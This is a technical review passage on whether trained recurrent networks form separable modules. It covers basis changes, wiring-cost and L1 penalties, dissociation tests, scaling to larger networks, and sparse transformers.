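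The 45-degree rotation and ReLU give different results depending on which is applied first. For the input (1, −1), applying ReLU first gives (0.71, 0.71), while rotating first gives (1.41, 0). Using smaller inputs doesn't reduce the relative difference, because dividing the input by 100 divides both results by 100. ReLU units whose total input is always positive behave like linear units, so some freedom to rotate remains among them.

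Reordering units and flipping their signs are the only changes of basis that commute exactly with tanh, but tanh is nearly linear close to zero. When the input (0.1, 0.1) is rotated by 45 degrees, the second unit is 0.1410 if tanh is applied before the rotation and 0.1405 if it is applied after. For (1, 1), the values are 1.08 and 0.89. A tanh network with low activity can therefore be rotated almost freely, and its update rule does little to favor keeping separate computations in separate units.

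This argument shows only that a rotated ReLU network is a different network, not that training is more likely to produce the version in which each unit does one job.

An L1 penalty can favor networks whose memories line up with single units. In the two-unit example, the absolute weights add up to 1.4 before the rotation and 1.8 after it. For a rotation by an angle θ, the sum is 1.4 + 0.4|sin 2θ|, which is lowest when the memories line up with the units. The sum of the squared weights is 1.06 at every angle, so an L2 penalty does not favor any rotation. A wiring cost does not penalize self-connections, so it is zero for the original network and 0.4 times the distance between the units for the rotated one. But if both memories had a self-connection of 0.9, no rotation would change W, and only a penalty on the input and output weights could align the memories with the units.

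### Searching for separable subspaces

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, by Saha, Bergen and Khosla, describes a search for such hidden modules in trained RNNs. Their 256-unit networks learned 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks. The softplus and tanh versions used the same update rule, and both exceeded 95 percent accuracy on every task, which makes the comparison cleaner than the original.

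They multiplied the hidden state by a matrix R and divided the result into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. They trained R together with linear readouts so that each task's part was enough to produce that task's answers. R came from one of three families:

- A **permutation**, which makes each part a set of units.
- An **orthogonal** matrix, which rotates the state.
- An **invertible** matrix, which can also stretch and skew it, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

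To remove a part, they applied R at every time step, set the part to zero, applied R⁻¹ and let the network continue. They summarized the damage with an index of double dissociation:

DDI = max(0, min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B)).

Here s_A is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing the part for A, and c_A is the drop after removing the part for B. The index is therefore the smaller of the two intended effects minus the larger of the two side effects.

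One experiment used ten tanh networks that saw noisy motion and colour at the same time and had to report whichever a cue indicated. With an invertible R, the average accuracies were:

| Part removed | Motion decisions | Colour decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops average 0.364 and 0.314 and the side effects 0.026 and 0.036, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. The index could hardly exceed 0.37, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Permutations and rotations gave values near zero in this experiment, however many dimensions each part had.

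For the other networks, Saha and colleagues compared an Anti task with a task that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli:

| How they chose the parts | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Trained permutation | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network has functional modules, but they are subspaces that each involve multiple units. Driscoll and colleagues suspected this in their work on dynamical motifs. In the softplus network, selecting whole units is enough to get most of the separation.

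The softplus network's index of 0.73 means that both intended drops were at least 0.73, so its accuracy on the choice task fell to 27 percent or less. A network that had lost only the comparison could still pick one of the two stimuli at random and be right about half the time. The removed part therefore carried more than the comparison, perhaps the whole route from stimulus to response in that task.

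### Could the search find separation too easily?

A 256-dimensional state has many directions, and the search was designed to find separable ones. Saha and colleagues started the more flexible maps from the stricter ones and kept the version of each map with the largest intended drops during training. This favours high scores but doesn't guarantee them. The softplus network scored slightly lower with an invertible map than with a rotation, even though every rotation is an invertible map.

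The controls show that flexibility alone doesn't produce a high index. In the motion and colour networks, the trained maps averaged 0.261 in this test, while random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. These controls are fairly easy to pass, though, because removing a subspace unrelated to either decision does little damage.

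Pairs of tasks that share computations are a harder test, and the search failed to separate them. For the choice task and its delayed version, the highest index at any setting was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. For the choice task and a version in which the network must ignore one modality, the figures were 0.048 and 0.002. The network receives a separate cue for each task, so a search could succeed just by finding the directions that carry the cues. These failures make that explanation less likely, because the overlapping tasks had separate cues too.

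The controls support the claim that the dissociation reflects something in the network, but they don't show that the subspaces can be studied one at a time. In the motion and colour networks, removing the remainder lowered performance on both kinds of decision by about 15 points, so both depended on activity outside their own subspaces. With a nonlinear φ, the new state in rotated coordinates is Rφ(R⁻¹y), where y is the rotated input. Applying R⁻¹ mixes the subspaces before φ acts on them, so one subspace can influence another even if R W R⁻¹ is block-diagonal, which doesn't happen with exact blocks of units.

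Subspaces, like units, need a causal test. In the same networks, a single direction for motion and another for colour each predicted about three quarters of the variation in the strength of the evidence, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The index levelled off only when each part had about 15 to 20 dimensions.

### When one variable per unit is the cheapest code

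Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, offer a reason why units that can't be negative might specialize. They consider units whose activity is a weighted sum of independent variables plus a baseline:

z_j = Σ_k v_jk e_k + β_j.

Each variable e_k has mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −r to r. Activity can't be negative, and the total variance of the units is fixed at C so that they must carry some information. By the theorem, each unit encodes at most one variable in any code that minimizes average squared activity.

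The proof depends on the baseline. Because the variables are independent, all of them can take their worst values at once, so unit j needs a baseline of at least r Σ_k |v_jk|. The average squared activity is the variance plus the squared baselines. With the lowest possible baselines, it comes to

(1 + r²/σ²) C + r² Σ_j Σ_(k≠l) |v_jk| |v_jl|.

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no unit combines two variables.

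Independence turns out to be more than the argument needs. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derive an exact condition for a linear network that must reproduce its variables s_j from nonnegative units, with as little squared activity and squared weight as possible. After centring every variable on zero, and flipping its sign if necessary so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, the units separate the variables if and only if

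(min w·s)² + Σ_(j≠k) w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s_j)²

for every mixture w of two or more variables. The minima run over the data, and the angle brackets denote an average. The left side contains the squared baseline of a mixed unit and a correction for correlation, and the right side contains the squared baselines of separate units. Mixing pays if the variables never reach their minima together.

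Two small datasets show the difference. Each has four equally likely points, and the variables are uncorrelated in both. The table gives the average squared activity of two units with the lowest possible baselines:

| Possible values of (s₁, s₂) | One variable per unit | Both units rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

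In the first dataset, both variables can be −1 at once, so a mixed unit needs a high baseline. In the second, they are never both −1, and the mixed code has the lower penalty. If the units could be negative, as tanh units can, they would need no baseline, and the two codes would have the same penalty in each row.

Dorrell and colleagues also apply the idea to linear RNNs that produce two oscillations. These could occupy separate blocks of W, since neither needs to influence the other. But if one frequency is an integer multiple of the other, the lowest-energy nonnegative code mixes them. For example, cos t and cos 2t are never both −1, because cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is −1. Their sum never falls below −1.125, so the baseline that keeps a mixed unit nonnegative has a square of 1.27, compared with a total of 2 for two separate units. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the pair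 comes arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the theory predicts separate units. ReLU networks trained on a similar task followed the same pattern.

In another experiment, linear RNNs moved through simulated rooms and output their own position and their displacement from a reward. They used separate units for the two variables as long as the reward was in a random place in some of the rooms. When the reward was always in one of two fixed places, the units mixed the two variables. A designer who wants one variable per unit might therefore have more success changing the training data than adding a penalty.

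The theory only partly explains the difference between softplus and tanh networks. Whittington and colleagues found that their linear networks separated the variables only when all the constraints were in place, including a penalty on activity. Saha and colleagues describe no such penalty in the training of their 11-task networks. Whittington and colleagues also suggest that their theory may explain why animals trained on several tasks use different neurons for each, but the second row of the table is a reason for caution. If a network does one task at a time, each task's variables rest while another task runs, and the linear theory can then favour sharing units. A nonlinear network could instead switch off one task's units during the others, but the theorems don't cover this.

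Nonlinear codes are a more general gap. In a correction to their paper, Whittington and colleagues give an example of a nonlinear mixed code that needs half the activity of the best linear code. Their evidence for nonlinear networks comes from simulations. In one, a network with five hidden ReLU layers received inputs that were a nonlinear function of the variables. Its early layers stayed mixed, and only the later layers separated the variables.

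Some units may also seem to encode several variables when they encode only one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded one object. To an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third would seem to respond to both of those two.

### Changing the basis after training

An investigator can also train the network without an added penalty and look for a better basis afterwards. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this as part of a method that turns small trained RNNs into Python programs. For each of 62 tasks on lists of bits or integers, they looked for the smallest network that reached perfect accuracy, then simplified its weights.

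If the update is linear apart from a constant, they replace W with R W R⁻¹, choosing R so that the result is in Jordan normal form. For most matrices, this form has the eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Using it would turn the rotated two-unit network back into one with self-connections of 0.9 and 0.5. They convert each pair of complex eigenvalues into a 2 by 2 block, which corresponds to an oscillation. They also simplify the input weights and constants, and round any weight within 0.01 of an integer.

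One network output the sum of the last five numbers it received. Without these steps, the extracted program had five variables that depended on one another through formulas with constants such as 190 and 472. With these steps, each variable took the previous value of the variable before it, and the output was the sum of all five. The five variables form a single chain, so W has no separate blocks, but the program is still easy to understand.

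The method produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues name two main causes of failure. One was strong nonlinearity and noise; the change of basis requires a linear update. The other was that some networks stored information in continuous quantities, while the method looks for bits and integers. They also found that a small L1 penalty during training sometimes helped by lining up the stored integers with the units, so the penalty and the change of basis can be used together.

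A change of basis can split almost every square matrix, including a random one, into blocks of one or two dimensions. Finding such blocks in a linear network is therefore not evidence that its task has separate parts. The investigator still has to check which inputs affect each block and which outputs depend on it.

### What a penalty can add and distort

In a linear network, a change of basis after training can provide most of what a penalty would. A penalty is more useful in a nonlinear network, where only blocks made of whole units evolve independently. If the penalty moves a computation from a subspace onto a set of units and removes their connections to the rest, the investigator can run that set by itself. A change of basis after training can't make this possible if the network's nonlinearity φ mixes the subspaces.

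If the aim is to explain a model already in use, retraining it with a penalty gives an explanation of a different model, which may solve the task in another way. A penalty may also break up a mixed code that suits the task, such as the one for two related frequencies, and representing them separately then takes more activity.

An L1 penalty also does not necessarily favour variables that an investigator would recognize. Suppose two linear units stand for the temperatures of two rooms, each with a self-connection of 0.5 and a connection of 0.4 to the other. The absolute weights add up to 1.8. A 45-degree rotation replaces these units with one for the sum of the temperatures and one for the difference, with self-connections of 0.9 and 0.1 and no connection between them. The total falls to 1.0, so the penalty favours the rotated network even though neither of its units stands for a single room.

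The index of double dissociation could help show whether a penalty creates separation or only aligns it with the units. Without a penalty, the tanh network scored 0.00 for whole units and 0.37 for a rotation. If training with a penalty raised the whole-unit score to 0.37 and left the rotation score unchanged, the penalty would only have aligned existing modules with the units. If both scores rose, the two computations would also have become easier to separate.

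## Cost, size and whether the gains last in larger networks

Most of the evidence for structural modules in trained RNNs comes from networks with 100 to 400 hidden units. Blocks would help more in networks with thousands of units, where nobody can study W as a whole. A larger network has more room for separate modules but also many more possible connections between them.

### Fifty, one hundred and two hundred units

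In *Paying the price for reach*, Aslan and Nitschke tested the effect of network size by training networks of 50, 100 and 200 ReLU units with the seRNN penalty on distance and communicability. They varied the penalty strength λ from 0.01 to 0.25 and did 20 training runs for each combination of size and strength.

The task imitates foraging. The network receives one of four seasons as input for 20 steps. After a 10-step delay, it receives a food in one of six colours for 20 steps and outputs whether to eat it. Yellow food is safe in every season and black food in none. The other four colours are safe in one season each: red in autumn, blue in winter, green in spring and purple in summer.

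All three network sizes reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy under weak to moderate penalties. Under stronger penalties, the average accuracy of the 200-unit networks fell to 0.883 at λ = 0.16 and recovered to 0.913 at λ = 0.25, while the 50-unit networks stayed above 0.9. The differences between sizes weren't statistically significant at any λ.

A network with no memory of the season could still eat yellow food and refuse everything else. If all 24 combinations of season and colour are equally common, it would be right in 20 of them, an accuracy of 0.833. An average of 0.883 is therefore only 30 percent of the way from no memory to a perfect score. Six perfect networks and 14 with no memory of the season would give the same average. Some of the networks trained under strong penalties may have had no working memory of the season, in which case their modules would be weak evidence of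 how a network solves the task.

The task also doesn't require any connections between units. Take a unit with a self-connection of 1 that follows

h(t+1) = ReLU(h(t) + 0.05 a(t) − 0.1 r(t)),

where a(t) is 1 while the network sees the autumn cue, and r(t) is 1 while it sees any food that isn't red. In autumn, the unit climbs to 1 during the cue and holds that value through the delay. Red food leaves it at 1, and any other food brings it down to 0 within 10 steps. At the end of the trial it is active only if the season was autumn and the food was red. Three similar units can handle the other seasons, and a fifth can respond to yellow. The network then eats if any of the five is active.

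The penalty ignores self-connections, so for any λ a network could solve the task perfectly with zero penalty by using only those connections. Networks that lost accuracy under strong penalties did so because training failed to find such a solution. The task also doesn't require any modules that appear in W. Khona and colleagues found the same weakness in the 20 cognitive tasks, which they solved with self-connections alone.

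### How modular the three sizes became

At λ of 0.05 or less, the 50-unit networks had a Q of about 0.26, significantly higher than the larger networks. Their Q then fell and rose again as λ increased. In the larger networks, Q increased with λ and reached about 0.15 to 0.18. For modules of equal weight, the formula that links Q to the weight between modules gives these shares:

| Q | 2 modules | 3 modules | 4 modules |
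|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (50 units, weak penalty) | 24% | 41% | 49% |
| 0.18 (larger networks, upper value) | 32% | 49% | 57% |
| 0.15 (larger networks, lower value) | 35% | 52% | 60% |
| 0 (chance) | 50% | 67% | 75% |

In the larger networks, about a third or more of the weight still ran between modules after the penalty had raised Q, so cutting the modules apart would remove a large part of W.

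The higher Q at 50 units may be due to size alone. For random networks with a fifth of all possible connections, the approximation of Guimerà and colleagues gives a Q of 0.25 at 50 units, 0.17 at 100 and 0.12 at 200. If each unit has 10 connections at all three sizes, the values are 0.25, 0.27 and 0.29. The comparison between sizes therefore depends on how sparse each network became.

### The same λ at different sizes

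Aslan and Nitschke conclude that the best penalty strength decreases as networks grow, but their accuracy results provide little support for this. Accuracy peaked at λ = 0.03 with 50 units, 0.05 with 100 and 0.01 with 200, so the most accurate setting rose before it fell. Aslan and Nitschke also recommend a single range, 0.05 to 0.10, as the best compromise between accuracy and structure.

The effect of a given λ depends on network size, too. The recurrent weights start as an orthogonal matrix, whose rows have length 1, so a typical weight is about 1/√N and the N² absolute weights add up to roughly 0.8 N^1.5. Connections also get longer as the grid grows.

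Communicability partly offsets this growth. In a dense random network, A, A², A³ and so on all have an average entry of about 1/N, because each row of the normalized matrix sums to about 1. The average C_ij is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + …)/N, or about 1.72/N. The next table shows the penalty at the start of training for units spaced 1 apart. The last three columns are relative to the 50-unit network.

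| Units | Connections between different units | Average length | Total weight × length | Total with communicability | Penalty per unit of weight, with communicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,450 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 39,800 | 3.9 | 13 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

When a network grows from 50 to 200 units, the total penalty triples, but the penalty on a given amount of weight falls by more than half. Whether the larger network is under more pressure depends on which of these matters more for learning. The relation between size and penalty also changes during training, because communicability in a sparse network depends mainly on how many connections each unit keeps. A fairer test would adjust λ at each size until the networks were equally sparse, then compare their modules.

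### Seventy to 312 units

The networks that Shakiba and colleagues based on mouse visual cortex provide a second comparison of sizes. They used the goal-and-options task of Achterberg and colleagues with 70, 160 and 312 units, always at λ = 0.3. Average accuracies over 20 runs were:

| Positions and penalty | 70 units | 160 units | 312 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No positions, L1 | 0.624 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
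| Grid, distance | 0.623 | 0.624 | 0.628 |
| Grid, distance and communicability | 0.900 | 0.756 | 0.624 |
| Real positions, distance and communicability | 0.914 | 0.766 | 0.628 |
| The same, with starting weights from recorded activity | 0.973 | 0.956 | 0.917 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. The standard seRNN (third row) does well at 70 units, but at 312 units it does no better than the L1 network.

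Longer connections can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Shakiba and colleagues scaled the real positions to run from 0 to 1 along each axis at every network size, yet accuracy fell just as far in the fourth row. A lack of capacity doesn't explain the drop either, since networks with different starting weights did well at 312 units.

The more likely problem is that training gets stuck. On a task where the network must remember whether to respond or hold still, the grid networks stayed near chance at all three sizes, even though a single unit could hold that cue through a self-connection, which has no distance penalty. The L1 networks also failed at every size, which suggests that λ = 0.3 was too strong for them. Shakiba and colleagues chose λ in pilot experiments and used the same value for all network types. Training was also short, at 10 passes through 5,120 trials. That is a twentieth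 of what Aslan and Nitschke used, although pilot runs of 50 passes brought no real improvement.

Their Q values are also hard to compare across network sizes, because they calculated Q from the strongest 10 percent of connections. At that density, the random-network approximation gives a Q of about 0.33 for 70 units and 0.14 for 312. A Q of 0.4 would therefore be unremarkable in the smallest network but clearly above chance in the largest.

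### Beyond a few hundred units

Wiring-cost RNNs have generally been small. The 400-unit network of Liu and colleagues is among the largest, and only about 100 of its units remained important after training. Larger examples may exist, but results from networks this small can't show that the modules survive in networks large enough for practical use. Khona and colleagues used networks of 2,500 units, but these had a fixed local mask instead of a wiring cost.

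One reason to expect higher modularity scores (Q) in larger networks is geometric. On a grid of 16 by 16 by 16, or 4,096 units, the longest connection is 26 times as long as the shortest, compared with 6.4 times on the 100-unit grid, so the penalty differs more between local and distant connections. If only nearest neighbours are connected, with equal weights, and the larger grid is divided into eight equal cubes, one fifteenth of the connections run between cubes. Q is then 1 − 1/8 − 1/15 = 0.81, whereas the same kind of wiring gave 0.59 on the 100-unit grid.

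That grid performs no task, so a null model that preserves connection lengths matters even more for large seRNNs than for small ones.

### The cost of computing the penalty

A wiring cost needs one distance for every recurrent weight, so in a network of N units the computation grows with N². Communicability also needs a matrix exponential, which takes a number of operations that grows with N³. A standard routine uses around 15 matrix multiplications, each with about 2N³ operations.

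For comparison, a training step with 128 trials of 50 time steps, as in the foraging experiment, takes about 6 × 128 × 50 × N² operations for the recurrent weights. The factor of 6 covers the forward pass and computing the gradients.

| | N = 100 | N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent weights, and distances | 10,000 of each | 16.8 million of each |
| Memory for each matrix, at 4 bytes per entry | 40 kilobytes | 67 megabytes |
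| Operations on recurrent weights per training step | 0.38 billion | 0.64 trillion |
| Operations for one matrix exponential | 0.03 billion | 2.1 trillion |

Calculating the exponential adds about 8 percent to the rest of the recurrent computation at 100 units, takes about as long as the rest at 1,280 units, and takes more than three times as long at 4,096. Calculating its gradient adds further work.

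The matrix exponential wouldn't necessarily make a large seRNN impractical, because training computes it only once per update, however many examples the update uses. With batches of 500,000 time steps, as in language model training, it would add only about 4 percent to the computation at 4,096 units. A designer could also drop communicability from the penalty and keep only the distances.

With k = 30, each round of unit swapping in BIMT tests about 15 percent of all possible pairs in a 400-unit network but only 1.5 percent in a 4,096-unit network. Keeping the same coverage would require a much larger k or many more rounds.

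The computation required thus doesn't fully explain why wiring-cost RNNs have remained small. Their designers mostly wanted to model how brains perform short laboratory tasks, for which 100 units are enough.

### Pruned networks that people used

Researchers pruned networks of practical size much earlier. In 2017, Narang and colleagues pruned speech recognizers with layers of 1,760 units. A year later, Kalchbrenner and colleagues introduced WaveRNN, a recurrent network that generates speech one audio sample at a time. After pruning, it could produce high-quality speech in real time on a phone's processor. Large sparse versions performed better than small dense ones with the same number of remaining weights, even when pruning had removed more than 96 percent of the large network's original weights.

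The pruning was meant to make these networks faster. The main results cover accuracy, sound quality and running time, and don't show whether the surviving weights formed modules.

With 4 percent of the weights left in a layer of 1,000 units, a random network would stay connected and have a Q of about 0.08. A much higher Q in a pruned speech network would therefore be interesting, and anyone with the trained weights could measure it without further training.

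### Large recurrent models have little left to separate

Recurrent language models have returned in recent years, but many of them no longer have a dense W. The reason is the speed of training. An ordinary RNN has to compute its states in order, which leaves much of a modern processor idle. A linear recurrence with one weight per unit avoids this:

h_i(t+1) = a_i(t) h_i(t) + b_i(t).

Two successive steps combine into one step of the same form, with weight a_i(t+1) a_i(t) and input a_i(t+1) b_i(t) + b_i(t+1). A processor can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so cover 4,096 steps in 12 rounds. If W were dense, every combination would require multiplying two N by N matrices, which takes on the order of N³ operations instead of N.

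Mamba, a family of models introduced in 2023, uses recurrences of this kind. The weights a_i(t) depend on the input, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. No state variable feeds directly into another through the recurrence, so in the terms used for ordinary RNNs, W is already diagonal and every block has size one. Dense matrices before and after the recurrence mix information between channels.

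Those matrices hold almost all the weights, about 101 million in an original Mamba layer of width 4,096 with the usual settings. The parameters that set the decay of the state number about 131,000, so a wiring cost on the recurrence would apply to only a tiny fraction of the layer.

xLSTM, a 2024 successor to the LSTM, comes in two kinds of layer. One has recurrent weights within groups of units called heads but none between heads, so its W is block-diagonal by design. With four equal heads, its Q would be 0.75 before training starts. The other kind has no weights from one hidden state to the next. As Béna and Goodman's experiments with designed modules showed, blocks imposed in this way don't necessarily specialize.

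Researchers have also found ways to train nonlinear recurrences in parallel. *ParaRNN: Unlocking Parallel Training of Nonlinear RNNs for Large Language Models* (2025), which is unrelated to the network of the same name by Cai and colleagues, reports that classical RNNs trained this way can compete with modern architectures. This does not necessarily make a dense W practical. One common approach guesses all the states at once, replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation around the guess, solves that and repeats. Each round has to combine the same kind of matrices as before, which is a strong reason to keep them diagonal or in small blocks.

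*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, a 2026 study of recurrent layers built from complex artificial neurons, found that performance rose steadily with connectivity. Larger networks also did better when recurrent connections made up a larger share of all their inputs. If that result holds generally, a penalty that removes recurrent connections could reduce accuracy more as networks grow. Such networks could still have modules, though, since the additional connections could lie within groups.

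In the diagonal models, any modules would have to be found in the dense matrices between recurrences. Training could penalize those matrices too, much as BIMT first did in feedforward networks and as Shi and colleagues did with sparsity. Whether blocks stay exactly separate over time would then depend on the whole stack of layers, because two channels that don't interact in one recurrence can still affect each other in the next layer.

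### Sparse weights in transformers

Evidence from larger models comes mainly from networks without recurrence. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. After every training step, they kept only the weights largest in magnitude, and they gradually reduced the number kept over the first half of training. The sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

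To test whether this made the models easier to interpret, they used 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and channels, that could still perform it when everything else was fixed at its average activity. Among models with similar overall performance, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact sparse model severely harmed the model's performance on that task.

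The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. In another task, the model measured the depth of nested lists by averaging over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted from that circuit that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on long lists, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

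These circuits aren't separate blocks. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The corresponding components for nested lists have 283 such connections. Researchers can explain how a circuit performs its task but can't treat it as an independent part of the network. The tests also examine one task at a time, so they don't show a double dissociation.

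When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Making a model sparser without changing its size made it more interpretable but reduced its performance. They struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

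Sparse networks are inefficient partly because of hardware. On an Nvidia H100, the units built for multiplying dense matrices perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the units that can handle scattered weights efficiently. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the two models' activities to translate into each other at every layer, then changed an interpretable channel in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote, though a second example worked less well. If such a link also works for more complex behaviour, it could address the objection that an explanation of a model retrained with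 a penalty doesn't explain the original model.

A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. It leaves open whether the weights form groups.

### Preset groups and competition

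Gao and colleagues did not penalise any particular position in a matrix. Other researchers divide the units into groups and discourage weights between the groups. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) argue in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that this "clusterability" approach harms accuracy and fails to give the groups meaningful roles.

Their own results show little harm to accuracy. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, the clustered network scored 57.7 percent and the ordinary one 58.8 percent. On a second set of images, the clustered network scored 49.0 percent and the ordinary one 47.8 percent, a difference within the variation between runs.

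The second criticism has more support. In one test, a layer of 512 units was divided into four groups to measure how much information the most active group gives about the image's class. The result was 0.049 in the clustered network and 0.036 in the ordinary one, out of a possible 1.39.

Their alternative makes the groups compete instead of constraining the weights directly. For each image, only the most active group stays on. One loss term favours a clear winner for each image, and another favours equal use of all groups across images. Accuracy was 57.8 percent, and the information rose to 0.649. With 16 groups instead of 4, accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

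Rossigneux and Haroun also removed one group at a time. They assigned each class to the group that most often won for it, then compared the loss of accuracy on a group's own classes with the loss on all others:

| Layer and training | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, competition | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 |
| Second layer, clustered weights | 37.4 points | 15.5 points | 21.9 |
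| Second layer, ordinary | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 |
| Third layer, competition | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 18.2 |
| Third layer, clustered weights | 24.5 points | 10.6 points | 13.9 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 |

In the second layer, competition made damage hardly more selective than ordinary training did, despite the large increase in information. Clustered weights made damage the most selective, although a few groups accounted for most of the classes. In the third layer, competition produced the most selective damage. A penalty on weights between groups can thus make lesions more selective even when the groups' activity carries little information about the class, so measuring activity alone would have understated the penalty's effect.

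Larger problems may also need much more data before modules appear. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) studies networks with D inputs, each of which should affect only its own output. The hidden layers grew in proportion to D, and modules emerged later in training when D was larger. The paper's theory requires about βD examples in every small region of the input space, where β is a constant. If each region spans half the input space in each dimension, the total is βD × 2^D. With β = 1, that is 64 examples for D = 4, about 10,000 for D = 10 and about 21 million for D = 20.

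The theory deals with fixed inputs, and an RNN could avoid some of this growth by reusing W at every time step. But the estimate is another reason to vary the number of task components along with the number of units. Aslan and Nitschke used the same foraging task at all three sizes, so their larger networks had more units but no more parts of the task to separate.
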